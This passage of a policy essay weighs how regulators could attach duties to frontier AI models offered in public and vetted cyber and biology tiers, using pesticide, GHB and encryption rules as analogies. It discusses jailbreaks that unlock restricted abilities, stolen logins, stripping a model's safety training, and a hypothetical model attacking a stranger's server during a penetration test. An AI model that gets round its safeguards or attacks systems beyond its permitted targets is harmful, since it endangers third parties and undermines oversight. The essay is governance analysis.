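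A weaker prediction is more plausible. A developer that gets no regulatory credit for strict filters will probably loosen them sooner when programmers complain about false alarms. Anthropic loosened Fable's cyber filters in September, but it had an obvious reason to stop interrupting legitimate work, and there is no way to tell whether a reward for strict filters would have changed its decision.

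### A permissive tier that arrives after the designation

Developers can change filters and user lists within days. According to TechInformed's summary of its April action plan, OpenAI wants to be able to tighten blocking, move customers to a lower tier or remove their access when it detects abuse. Regulators usually take longer. The American voluntary review lasts up to 30 days, and a provider the European Commission has designated under Annex XIII must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The June controls show that a government can act within a day, but they were an emergency measure.

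Suppose a regulator designates the example model on March 1, when its only tier scores 20. On June 1, the developer gives 40 firms a version that scores 80. By December, 2,000 firms have that version.

Under the public-tier rule, the designation stays the same throughout. The regulator would need regular reports on how many customers have the vetted version and on what terms, or it could not tell when a limited release had become a general commercial one. It would also need advance notice when the developer planned to loosen the public filters, and prompt notice when someone got past them, because both affect what the public version can do.

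Under the least-restricted-tier rule, the model belongs in the heavy category from June 1, even though the public version has not changed. If the regulator requires a 30-day review first, the 40 firms wait a month for a tool they may need. If the developer only has to send a notice, the firms can use the permissive version for a month while the developer has only light duties. The regulator could avoid both problems by applying the heavy duties provisionally from June 1 and finishing its review later. The developer would then have to prepare for those duties before earning anything from the program, which would again be hardest for a small company.

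The developer might also close the tier on July 1. If the designation ends on the same day, the developer can reopen the tier for a month whenever an important client asks. Keeping the designation for another six months would make this unprofitable, but it would also make an honest one-month pilot very expensive.

Developers would face reviews often. Between the Glasswing launch in April and the new program in October, Anthropic expanded or replaced its vetted access at least five times, about once every five weeks. If each change had required a 30-day review beforehand, a review would have been open for more than half of that period.

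A regulator could reduce the burden by reviewing changes to what a tier permits and requiring only a notice when the developer adds customers to an approved tier. After recent attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered Daybreak access to the affected states and utilities. A month's wait would have made the offer much less useful, and adding those customers did not require a new kind of access.

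The developer could also ask the regulator to base the designation on the most permissive version it plans to sell. Less permissive tiers released later would need only a notice. This would make the designation more stable, but the heavy duties would begin before any customer had the permissive version.

### Who picks the trusted users?

Neither rule determines who may join a vetted program, and many people object to the way companies and governments decide this now.

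People who want wider access argue that restricting it can leave defenders exposed. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) accepts that a small group can use a head start to fix software before attackers get similar models. But downloadable models trail the best ones by only about eight months, and hospitals, utilities and ports often lack the staff to use the tools even if they get them. The paper also concedes that managed access slows the spread of benefits and makes developers' claims harder to check. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that banks and hospitals stay vulnerable while they wait for the strongest tools.

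Liverton Security reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, was not part of Glasswing and complained that it left out many projects the internet depends on. But he also thinks AI is better at finding bugs than fixing them, so wider access could overwhelm volunteer maintainers with reports.

Firms outside the programs have a more immediate worry. In May, Shah (2026) wrote in *The Glasswing Warning* that everyone beyond the first small circle of partners was "on its own". Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* predicts that many poorly funded organizations will move to services run by the few companies with advanced access. That might protect them well, but would make them dependent on those companies.

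The two developers also disagree about how selective to be. OpenAI wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it still sets the criteria for access, and in September it announced that it would offer Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, a decision that is hard to separate from foreign policy. Anthropic began with a short list it chose itself, but suggested that an independent body of public and private organizations might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing.

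Critics don't want companies to have this much discretion. Axios reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Just Security argues that Glasswing leaves too much to individual companies' judgment. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, want the federal government to lead, partly because it has classified threat intelligence that developers can't see.

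Others distrust the government's choices at least as much. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are refused access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about the American "trusted partner" program. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, who calls the government's unpublished framework a "de facto licensing regime".

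Foreign defenders may have to satisfy both an American company and the American government to get access to restricted models. According to Just Security, officials reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to add 70 organizations to Glasswing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes concern that most countries would lack access to these models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that allied defenders need the same abilities that justify the restrictions.

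Claims Journal reports that Anthropic and the US government now jointly vet each member of the Specialized tier. This puts a check on Anthropic's choices, but it also means applicants must satisfy both the company and the government.

The rules differ in when admitting a customer would add to a developer's duties. Under the public-tier rule, a new vetted customer adds none unless the customer list grows enough to count as public. Under the least-restricted-tier rule, the first customer may put the whole model in the heavy category, after which more customers add no further duties. This stricter rule would therefore discourage small programs much more than large ones. A developer that had already accepted the heavy duties would have a reason to admit more paying customers to help cover the cost.

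## Could each tier carry its own conditions?

Under the public-tier and least-restricted-tier rules, one version's test score determines every duty. Under a split designation, some duties apply to the underlying model regardless of who uses it, and the rest apply to one tier. American law already takes roughly this approach to pesticides, a sedative drug and encryption products.

### One pesticide in two classes

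Under U.S. Congress' *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (2019), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classifies each pesticide for general use or restricted use. A pesticide goes into both classes if some of its uses are safe enough for anyone and others are not. The manufacturer must keep the directions for the two classes clearly separate, and the EPA can require different packaging for each so that buyers can tell them apart. Usually, only a certified applicator or someone working under one may apply a pesticide for a restricted use.

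The EPA considers what a pesticide may generally do when people apply it as directed "or in accordance with a widespread and commonly recognized practice", so it doesn't have to assume that people follow the label. Applied to AI, this test would count a jailbreak that thousands of people had copied against the public tier, but not a trick known to one research team. That seems a sensible middle course between assuming that the safeguards always work and assuming that they never do. But because the test covers only what "generally" happens, a regulator could miss a rare misuse with enormous consequences.

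The Act also gives manufacturers procedural rights. The EPA must give at least 45 days' notice before it moves a use from general to restricted. A manufacturer can petition to move a use from restricted to general, and the EPA must answer within 60 days and explain any refusal. A court can review the refusal. Anthropic had no comparable rights in June 2026. But a 45-day notice period is much too long when a jailbreak is spreading on social media.

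The closest parallel to Fable and Mythos is a clause that lets the EPA allow a different warning for a diluted antimicrobial pesticide than for its concentrate, if the manufacturer supplies adequate data. A user can't easily turn the diluted solution back into concentrate, and doing so would produce only one bottle. But someone with a universal jailbreak could turn Fable into something close to Mythos and post the instructions for others.

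### GHB as a street drug and a medicine

GHB is a sedative that criminals have used in sexual assaults, but it is also a medicine for people with narcolepsy. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2000) put GHB in Schedule I, the strictest category, and put any GHB medicine that regulators might later approve in Schedule III. Regulators approved the first such medicine in 2002.

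The officials set the duties one by one instead of moving every duty down two schedules for the approved product. They also created a third set of duties for GHB in authorized drug studies.

| Duty | GHB in general | GHB in authorized studies | Approved medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with the DEA | Schedule I | Schedule I | Schedule III |
| Secure storage by makers and distributors | Schedule I | Schedule III | Schedule III |
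| Special order form for each shipment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Criminal penalties | Schedule I | Schedule I | Schedule I |

This is a split designation in all but name. The criminal penalties follow the substance, while storage depends on the version.

For AI, secure storage requirements should instead follow the underlying model. A health department letter that the DEA published with the rule said that none of the reported abuse involved GHB taken from an authorized study, and that the drug was so easy to make from common materials that studies were unlikely to become a source. That reasoning doesn't apply to a frontier model, because a thief can't make its weights at home and so has good reason to steal them.

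The approved medicine, Xyrem, also carries conditions for everyone who handles it. FDA's *Xyrem (sodium oxybate) Information* states that only certified doctors can prescribe it and only certified pharmacies can dispense it, by shipping it directly to enrolled patients. The first shipment can contain at most a month's supply. Pharmacies must report suspected abuse, and either the pharmacy or the doctor can remove a patient from the program.

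When a generic version arrived in 2017, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the two programs share information about overlapping prescriptions and people removed for suspected abuse. AI developers could similarly share information about revoked accounts. Otherwise, a hacker who lost access to Daybreak Red for attacking strangers' systems could apply to Anthropic the next day.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, a patient already has the full drug, so nothing in the GHB rules corresponds to a jailbreak. The rules address the risk that a patient or pharmacy will pass the drug on, which is more like a stolen login. Second, a stolen login keeps working until someone cancels it, unlike a stolen bottle, which runs out. A monthly limit on requests would imitate the limit on the drug's supply, though even a small allowance might be enough for hacking.

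### Encryption that ships locked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that handled the June controls on Fable and Mythos, also runs the export rules for encryption. BIS's *Mass market (Section 740.17)* explains that some products move into a less restricted category "based on the way they are sold". BIS considers the price, the quantity sold, the skill needed to use the product, the typical customer and whether the seller turns buyers away. Digital forensics tools and network infrastructure never qualify, however widely a company sells them.

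Wide sale therefore leads to lighter treatment, which would be a strange result for AI if more users mean more expected harm. A plausible reason is that a government gains little by restricting something any shop will sell. That argument has some force for a model whose weights anyone can download, but not for Fable, which Anthropic can switch off. The list of exclusions may be more useful, because a regulator could name functions, such as building working exploits, that never get public-tier treatment.

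The rules for locked functions resemble access tiers more closely. A manufacturer can ship a product with its encryption disabled until the customer obtains a license key, which must be tied to one item or one customer. BIS's *Cryptographic Activation* explains that the main encryption control does not cover the locked product. The control does cover a product whose encryption works without a key or, as BIS puts it elsewhere, "has been activated". On this approach, Fable would be the locked product and Mythos the activated one, so the same weights could have two classifications.

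But if the lock doesn't use a secure mechanism, BIS treats the product as controlled even while it is locked. For AI, this is the most important detail in the three precedents. A license key either matches or doesn't, and engineers can check how hard it would be to forge, whereas a classifier has to infer what people mean and is sometimes wrong. On a strict reading, probably no public model has a secure lock, so Fable would belong in the same category as Mythos. A regulator who wants to keep them in separate categories has to decide how much resistance is enough, and how long a lock can stay broken before it no longer counts as secure.

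### Duties that follow the underlying model

The duty to secure the weights should apply to the underlying model because anyone who stole them could bypass every tier's safeguards. The developer needs the same protection however many vetted customers it has, even if it closes the vetted tier. If it has trained a separate cyber variant, as OpenAI has, that variant's weights need at least as much protection.

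Testing the model with its safeguards removed shows the capabilities such a thief would get, and roughly what a universal jailbreak would unlock. The developer must run this test once for each set of weights, so a new tier that changes only the filters doesn't require another. A variant with further training needs its own test. The general model still needs one too, because OpenAI's general model beat its cyber variant on some tests.

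Tying this duty to the model also removes some of the bad incentives of the least-restricted-tier rule. The developer must run the test even if it has only a public tier, so it can't avoid the test by canceling a program for defenders. Lending an unfiltered copy to an outside evaluator doesn't add to the developer's duties either.

Serious incidents from all tiers belong in one report because tiers that share weights probably share faults. If Mythos attacks a stranger's server during a customer's penetration test, Fable may have the same tendency. If a regulator investigates after three similar incidents but counts each tier separately, two incidents in each of three tiers would not trigger an investigation, even though there had been six in total. A single reporting duty also covers staff and evaluators, who may not count as tiers but whose tests produced several of the summer's incidents.

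Developers may hide incidents if reporting them could lead to lawsuits. *Sovereign by necessity* therefore recommends liability protection for developers who disclose incidents, along with secure channels for sharing what attackers did. The protection would have to be narrow, because a developer that promptly reported a break-in should still be responsible for any weak security that allowed it.

### Conditions that follow the tier

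Identity checks should depend on what access would let a user do. Checking the passports of 50 million people before they use a model that won't write exploits would cost a great deal and prevent little harm. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) suggest stricter checks for more dangerous tools. The lightest check confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. The next adds a video call or government ID, plus evidence, such as publications, that the user is a scientist. For the most dangerous tools, the developer also verifies the user's specific project, perhaps by calling a colleague who knows about it.

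Permitted uses differ by tier because customers do different legitimate work. A cyber customer needs permission to attack systems that it owns or has a contract to test, but a virologist has no use for that permission. These terms work like the separate directions on a pesticide label.

The right amount of logging depends on how much harm a user could do and how sensitive the records are. A penetration tester's log may list unfixed holes in a client's network, and a biologist's may contain an unpublished discovery. For most public conversations, keeping a detailed record has no comparable security benefit to justify it.

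Account security should be stricter for tiers where a login is harder to get legitimately. A stolen cyber login gives a thief access he could not otherwise get, while a stolen public login mostly gives him what he could have had by signing up.

A cap on each organization's users limits how many people there could leak access, but the total still grows as more organizations join the tier. If each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access in a year, a firm with 75 users has about a 7% chance of at least one leak. Across a hundred such firms, with 7,500 users, at least one leak is almost certain. A per-organization cap like Anthropic's therefore also needs either a cap on the whole tier or security requirements that rise as the tier grows.

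Tests should also differ by tier, because the correct response to a prompt can depend on who is asking. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts that 15 experts wrote by hand. A model should refuse 249 of them for everyone, refuse another 149 for the public but answer them for verified researchers, and always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless. A perfect public tier would refuse 398 prompts, while a perfect biology tier would refuse 249. A single refusal score for the whole model would count correct behavior in one tier as a failure in the other. The benchmark doesn't yet test resistance to jailbreaks, so a regulator would need a separate test for that.

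If access can be revoked by tier, a developer or regulator can stop the dangerous access without stopping the rest. In June 2026 the government restricted Fable and Mythos together, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* recommends schemes that keep access open for national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders even when officials restrict it for others. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for widening, rolling back or withholding access, which would let customers plan for a suspension instead of learning about it on the evening it happens.

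### When a jailbreak joins two tiers

All of these conditions assume that the tiers stay separate, so a split designation needs a rule for when they don't. One could be modeled on the encryption rules. The public tier would keep its lighter conditions only while its safeguards prevented its users from accessing most of the vetted tier's abilities.

The regulator could judge a jailbreak by how much of the gap between the tiers it closes. Suppose the limit is half the gap in hacking scores. If a jailbreak closes a quarter of the gap, the developer reports it and fixes it in the normal way. If it closes three quarters, the developer must treat the public tier as the cyber tier, for hacking only, until it fixes the jailbreak.

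No developer could check the identity of 50 million people overnight. In practice, the developer would block hacking requests or pass them to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when it sends them to Opus, and leave other uses alone. This wouldn't work if the jailbreak hid the request from the classifier. The developer might then have to widen the filter until it blocked a lot of ordinary programming, or take the public tier down.

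The limit of one half is arbitrary, and a regulator would need an exception for abilities that anyone can get elsewhere. Without that exception, restricting the public tier might annoy its users and barely slow an attacker.

### A developer with three tiers

A hypothetical developer has 50 million public users, a cyber tier for 8,000 people at 400 security firms, and a biology tier for 900 people at 60 laboratories. The cyber tier runs a variant with further training. The biology tier runs the same weights as the public tier, with some of the biology filters lifted.

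For the underlying model, the developer secures both files, tests both without safeguards and keeps one channel for reporting incidents. The conditions for each tier might look like this.

| Condition | Public tier | Cyber tier | Biology tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Email address or phone number | Government ID and proof of employer | Government ID, scientific record and project documents |
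| Permitted uses | No cyberattacks and no dangerous biology | Attacks on systems the customer owns or has permission to test | The approved project |
| Logging | Automated flags, with short retention | Full record, which staff open only after a flag | Patterns of use, with full records of flagged requests |
| Account security | Ordinary login | Hardware key and approved network addresses | Hardware key |
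| Cap on users | None | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Testing | Jailbreaks and wrongful refusals | Attacks outside the permitted targets | Refusal of weapons questions, answers to research questions |
| Revocation | One account | One account or the whole firm | One account or the whole project |

Customers also have duties. A security firm names the staff who need access, keeps written permission for every system it attacks and reports a lost access key within a day. A laboratory tells the developer when a project ends or a researcher leaves. The regulator approves the conditions, audits a sample of the developer's files and answers requests for changes by a deadline.

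Drug regulators usefully separate minor changes from major ones. *Supplement Approval*, a May 2025 FDA letter to the maker of Xyrem, has separate labels for minor changes to the drug's safety program, which the company submits as taking effect in 30 days, and major changes, which need approval first. Similarly, the AI developer might need only to give notice to add 20 firms below the cap, but would need approval to let cyber customers use the model to attack power-grid equipment.

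A drug company might belong to both vetted tiers. Its security staff would follow the cyber conditions, and its scientists would follow the biology conditions. If the developer offered the company a version with both the cyber and biology safeguards lifted, that would be a fourth tier, with its own tests and probably stricter conditions than either vetted tier.

Suppose someone steals a biologist's login. The laboratory reports it, and the developer revokes the account, examines its records and files an incident report. The cyber customers keep working and the public notices nothing. If the thief steals the weights instead, all the tiers are affected, and revoking accounts won't help.

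### Paperwork and the regulator's workload

The most obvious objection is that this would require a lot of rules. The GHB medicine Xyrem suggests how many can accumulate. *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science*, a survey of FDA safety programs, lists 71 assessment items for the generic version's program, compared with 36 for a multiple sclerosis drug and 8 for an HIV drug. The FDA also had to approve editorial changes to Xyrem's forms and brochures in 2025.

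The comparison with drug programs is discouraging, but the AI version would apply to few companies, and they already run most of these checks. Much of the extra work would come from each developer defining its tiers differently. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on common names for access levels. Their scheme for outside evaluators is a grid of seven kinds of security risk by six kinds of access, and it shows whether the developer, the evaluator or both are responsible for each control. A regulator could use a similar grid as a template, so that a company with one modest research tier wouldn't have to start from scratch.

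Regulators may also lack the staff to check whether the conditions work. SecureBio retested models over three months and found that their safeguards kept changing, which an annual inspection would have missed. Refusals of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell for GPT‑5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.8.

Automated tests can run every week, though, and a regulator doesn't have to vet each user. With the drug Xyrem, doctors and pharmacies do the daily checks on patients, and the FDA reviews the program. An AI regulator could similarly review how developers vet users, but each developer would be judging people who pay it, so someone would have to audit a random sample of approvals.

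### Privacy and small research groups

Detailed logs create a new target for hackers. Someone who broke into the cyber tier's records might find unfixed flaws in hundreds of companies' systems, along with instructions for exploiting them. Some laboratories may also refuse to use a model if the logs let its developer read their unpublished work.

Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that even simple monitoring, such as tracking the number and pattern of a user's requests, can reveal unusual behavior. A developer could therefore keep those figures for everyone and the full text only for flagged requests. Hurel and colleagues also recommend collecting no more data than a task requires. But keeping less data makes investigations harder, and a patient attacker who spreads a project over many weeks may look normal until it is too late. Encryption and strict rules on who can open the logs would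 reduce the conflict between privacy and investigation, but not remove it.

Small research groups have a different problem because, as Carter and Butchello acknowledge, tests of legitimacy tend to favor established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Their interviewees suggested flexible criteria, a human reviewer instead of purely automatic checks, and free or cheap access. Each of these helps, but a skilled liar can more easily fool a reviewer who relies on judgment.

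OpenAI plans to reach small cyber defenders through intermediaries. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* mentions security vendors, industry bodies and government-supported programs. This may suit a rural hospital that wants someone to fix its software, but it suits a university researcher less well because she needs to work with the model herself.

Developers could also use vetting as an excuse to turn away competitors. In its 2025 letter, the FDA reminded Xyrem's maker that the law forbids using the safety program to block or delay a rival version. An AI law could include a similar ban and give rejected applicants a right to reasons and an appeal. The pesticide law gives such rights to manufacturers, so extending them to users would be new.

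### Which tier caused the harm?

Suppose a criminal finds a flaw in a hospital's software with the public tier, uses a stolen login to the cyber tier to get an exploit for it, and writes the phishing emails with a free downloadable model. The developer's logs might show the first two steps but not the third. It would be hard to say which tier caused the attack, and the developer would have an incentive to blame the one with the lightest penalties.

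The GHB rules avoid much of this difficulty. The medicine carries the same criminal penalties as the street drug, so a dealer's penalty doesn't depend on whether the supply came from a pharmacy or an illegal laboratory. Penalties for failing to report an AI incident could likewise be the same for every tier.

A fine for breaking a tier condition need not depend on proof that the breach caused harm, either. If the developer promised to require hardware keys and didn't, the regulator can fine it whether or not anyone used the weak login to attack a hospital. A hospital suing over such an attack would have a harder case, because it would normally have to show what caused its losses. Good logs would help, which is a reason to keep more of them than if privacy were the only concern.

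### How published proposals divide access

Several authors have proposed tiers, but the tiers don't all classify the same thing. Carter and Butchello classify biological AI tools by risk and then ask whether the user gets the whole model or only hosted access, in which requests go to the developer's server.

| Risk of the tool | Who can have the full model | Who can have hosted access |
|---|---|---|
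| Very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

For any tool above the lowest risk level, hosted access has the requirements that the full model would have one risk level lower, because the developer can monitor how people use a hosted tool and keep the safeguards in place. This is similar to a split designation, in that the tool's risk level is fixed but the conditions depend on the kind of access. The framework is mostly about specialized tools, such as models that design proteins, and it relies heavily on the good faith of whoever checks the users. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares it with a proposal in *Science* for governing biological data,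 under which controls would apply before anyone trained a model on the data.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) put regulators or an independent body in charge instead of developers. Their three tiers are for learning, research and development, and frontier work. They score a system on its capability, autonomy, the field it serves, and its declared use and safety record. They then place the whole system in the highest tier that any of these indicates.

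That approach is stricter than a split designation. Toh and Jain would reserve systems "at or near the frontier" for vetted organizations and purposes. If a regulator judged Fable by its underlying capability, the public would probably lose all access to it. Their reasoning is strongest for downloadable models. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Tier conditions have little effect on such a model, because nobody can revoke a copy. A hosted model like Fable keeps its safeguards, so the argument for withdrawing it is weaker.

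For cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that developers promote access to low-risk abilities, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny the most dangerous to everyone except selected defenders. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also recommends verified access with monitoring over fully open or fully closed access, and warns that a fully closed model makes defense depend on "a vendor's private allocation decisions". Both proposals are mainly about who gets access, so neither settles which duties should attach to the weights.

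Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the American government to negotiate access for federal agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. They point out that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so permission to use it may not help a small utility. They also note that a program's security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner organization. That supports placing duties on customers, as in the three-tier example, and on suppliers.

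### Regulating the company instead

A legislature could avoid much of this by regulating developers instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the duties begin when a company's annual spending on AI research or computing passes a certain level. They estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems at the time.

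Their case rests on training compute being a poor way to identify dangerous models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that improved when it had more time to think, and a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at programming. Compute is also hard to count, because a regulator has to decide whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data.

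A company trigger makes the choice of tier much less important. Once Anthropic passed the spending level, it would have duties for Fable, Mythos, the versions its staff use and models it never released. Nobody would have to decide whether GPT‑5.6‑Cyber is the same model as GPT‑5.6 Sol. A developer could open or close a vetted tier without changing its legal category, so it couldn't escape the duties by canceling a program for defenders. The law could also cover problems that aren't specific to one model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

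But a regulator can't tell from a company's spending who should pass an identity check or how long to keep a log, so it would still need conditions for each tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements may concern the properties of models. The company trigger replaces only the threshold question of which models get the heavy duties. California's SB 53 already mixes the two approaches, since its strictest rules apply to companies that develop large models and have more than $500 million in revenue.

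The spending trigger also has gaps. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries, so a statute would have to count them together. Small developers are a harder problem. Carter and Butchello's examples of high-risk tools include a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory results. A university group might build one for a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately exclude narrow systems from their proposal, so a tool like that would need a rule based on what it can do.
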